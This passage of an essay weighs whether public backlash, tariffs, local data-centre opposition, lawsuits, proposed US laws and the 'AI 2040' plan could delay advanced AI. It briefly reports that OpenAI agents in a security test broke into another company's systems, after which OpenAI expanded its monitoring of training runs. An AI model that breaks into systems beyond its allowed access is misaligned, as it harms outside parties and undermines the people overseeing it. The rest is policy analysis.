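Trump's tone changed in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we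 oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). Public worry may have softened his language, but his condition about China is the same one that keeps the president in AI 2027 from slowing OpenBrain down.

### How long a delay would last

Even if a president gave in to public pressure, AI might not be delayed for long. Companies could lose some computing power once and then grow as fast as before. The pressure could instead slow their growth by making investors more cautious every year, or it could lead to a ceiling that nobody may exceed.

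Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, estimated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17% or more. In reply, Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted his estimate of this one-off loss but pointed out that the computing power used to train the largest AI grows about fourfold a year. They thought the tariffs might delay AGI by a few months at most.

The delay from lost computing power alone is even shorter. On a fixed budget, a 17% rise in costs leaves a company with 1/1.17, or about 85%, of the computing power it would have had. If its computing power grows fourfold a year, it makes up the loss in ln(1.17)/ln(4) years, or about 1.4 months. Losing half its computing power would delay it by ln(2)/ln(4) years, or six months.

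The table applies the same reasoning to a company that needs 16 times today's computing power. It assumes that computing power keeps growing fourfold a year except where noted, and that better algorithms do not reduce the amount needed.

| Effect of public pressure | Time to reach 16 times today's computing power |
|---|---|
| None | 24 months |
| Costs rise once by 17% | 25.4 months |
| The company loses half its computing power once | 30 months |
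| Growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year | 48 months |
| A ceiling at eight times today's level | Never, while the ceiling holds |

Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that a full recession might matter more than tariffs, but thought economic trouble would probably reduce AI's growing scale by only a constant percentage. That reasoning holds if the backlash causes a one-off loss, but not if it keeps investors away for years, because growth would then be slower and the delay would continue to lengthen.

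Better algorithms weaken all these limits because they let a company do more with the same chips. In AI 2027, algorithms and computing power each account for about half of normal progress, so six months of normal algorithmic progress would make up for losing half the chips. At September's research multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would make that much progress in about four days. The real delay would be longer, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Even so, taking chips from a company would slow it much more before the intelligence explosion than during it. A ceiling meant to last through an explosion would have to limit AI's capabilities as well as the number of chips used to train it.

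Yitzi's alternative scenario has a longer delay because protest, a market crash and a conflict over Taiwan all slow the growth of computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that at least one such shock is likely, and so concede that a scenario without any may well be too fast.

They concede much less about the public. If the shocks are independent and each has the 30% chance in their example, the chance of a crash or a war is 51%, and adding unrest raises the chance of at least one shock only to 66%. The chance of all three, as in Yitzi's story, is 2.7%. But the shocks probably aren't independent. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could crash the stock market, and the crash could cause unrest. If the shocks tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than 66%, but the chance of all three is higher than 2.7%. Several shocks at once are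 also more likely than one to slow growth for years.

### Taking away sites, staff and money

Local campaigns against data centres are the clearest case so far of a backlash that could deprive companies of computing power. Brookings describes data centres as the most visible part of AI, and so the target of wider frustration with it. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as many as in all of 2025. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment had stopped.

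Not all of this money is lost. Many delayed projects will go ahead, some companies will build elsewhere, and a project delayed in March and cancelled in August could appear in the figures twice. The total is also small compared with what companies plan to build. In *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*, the market research firm Industrial Info Resources counted about $3 trillion of American data-centre projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The $198 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 is about 7% of that.

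Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, permanently losing 7% of computing power would set companies back just under a month.

The 7% may understate what the campaigns could achieve if they continued. At the pace of early 2026, opponents would block or delay about $2 trillion of projects over five years, two-thirds of the total that Industrial Info Resources counts. That could slow growth year after year. But data centres take years to plan and build, so most of the effect would come towards the end of the decade, too late to do much to slow a race that ended in 2027.

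People could also make it harder for companies to find staff and investors. In 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the public might come to see AI research as shameful. Even without a new law, researchers would then leave for other well-paid software jobs, investors would sell their shares, and suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Miller thought AI researchers would be especially vulnerable to such a stigma because they are used to being admired.

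When Miller considered whether AGI would arrive by 2043, he expected unemployment to provoke a backlash in 5 to 20 years, so in 2028 at the earliest. A stigma that grew over a decade could badly damage an industry that still depended on people. In AI 2027, OpenBrain depends on its researchers less each month, and by September 2027 it has a system better than any of them, so resignations would slow it much less by then. Researchers who resigned over the danger would also leave the decisions to colleagues who worried less.

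### What binds the companies in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and tightened its own monitoring. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on its most capable models, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). Four months after the incident, California sued OpenAI over its safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). OpenAI kept developing new models, and the incident did not lead to a limit on how capable the next one could be.

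Another lawsuit could go much further by blocking further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for this on 12 November, relying on California's laws against unfair business practices and citing company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). A court order could bind all five companies without action by Congress or the president, but so far the nonprofits have only requested one.

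Companies that want to slow down face legal risks too. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four of them, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Public pressure might make each leading company willing to slow down if the others did, but they would still need a lawful way to agree to it.

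Congress could set limits and provide the authority to enforce them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not restrain a company like OpenBrain, which keeps its best systems for its own research. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest of the three to capping AI capabilities. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

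Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it was signed. If Trump signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, three months after superintelligence arrives even in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. A law passed after a leak like the scenario's in October 2027 would need to take effect within weeks to slow the race.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, which could weaken the main argument against slowing down. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). In AI 2027, China offers a treaty only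 after the leak, and in the race ending the president turns it down. The real talks began earlier than the scenario's, but neither country has agreed to limit what its companies build.

### A proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026, most of the team behind AI 2027 published a plan for such a limit, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

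In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explained how the plan works. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They move the chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect, so neither has to trust the other. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use it to work on making superintelligence safe.

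The authors do not recommend waiting much longer because they expect the deal to break down eventually, as nuclear agreements have. They also worry that a country could secretly make progress with the missing 1.5% of chips, and that cheaper training would eventually let small groups build dangerous AI.

Public pressure creates the opportunity for the plan to delay superintelligent AI until 2040. In the plan's story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates choose between five plans, from racing ahead to shutting development down. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that the people with a plausible plan ready then get their way. Alexander and his former co-authors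 therefore expect a political crisis over AI to be useful only if politicians already know how to use it. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that would probably not listen.

The timing now looks worse than it did in July. A president elected in November 2028 would take office in January 2029, and Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. In November, Lifland and his colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If an intelligence explosion then took a year, superintelligence could arrive before the new president took office.

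A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan neglects politics. The reader wrote that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, so public anger would not naturally lead them to a treaty. In an election about AI, the candidate with the simplest answer would win, and a government takeover of the companies is simpler than an inspection system shared with China. A takeover might satisfy voters without slowing AI development. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the government intervenes and OpenBrain ends up with more computing power.

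Critics also doubt that China would agree. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes the objection that China might accept equality with America but not a deal that locked in an American lead, while America would insist on keeping one. Ramez Naam thinks the controls on computing would be authoritarian in practice, whatever the intent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, worries that the plan would not be strict enough, though he hopes that trying it would persuade world leaders to shut development down.

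Mowshowitz cites COVID to answer the claim that such measures are politically impossible. Governments kept people at home for months and paid out trillions of dollars, which few would have believed in January 2020. But the danger from COVID was visible everywhere within weeks, and governments could act without their rivals' consent.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept this because they don't expect those events to happen. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, since people have ignored many warning signs already. Unemployment would also be a poor trigger in AI 2027, where it is still within its normal range two months before superintelligence.
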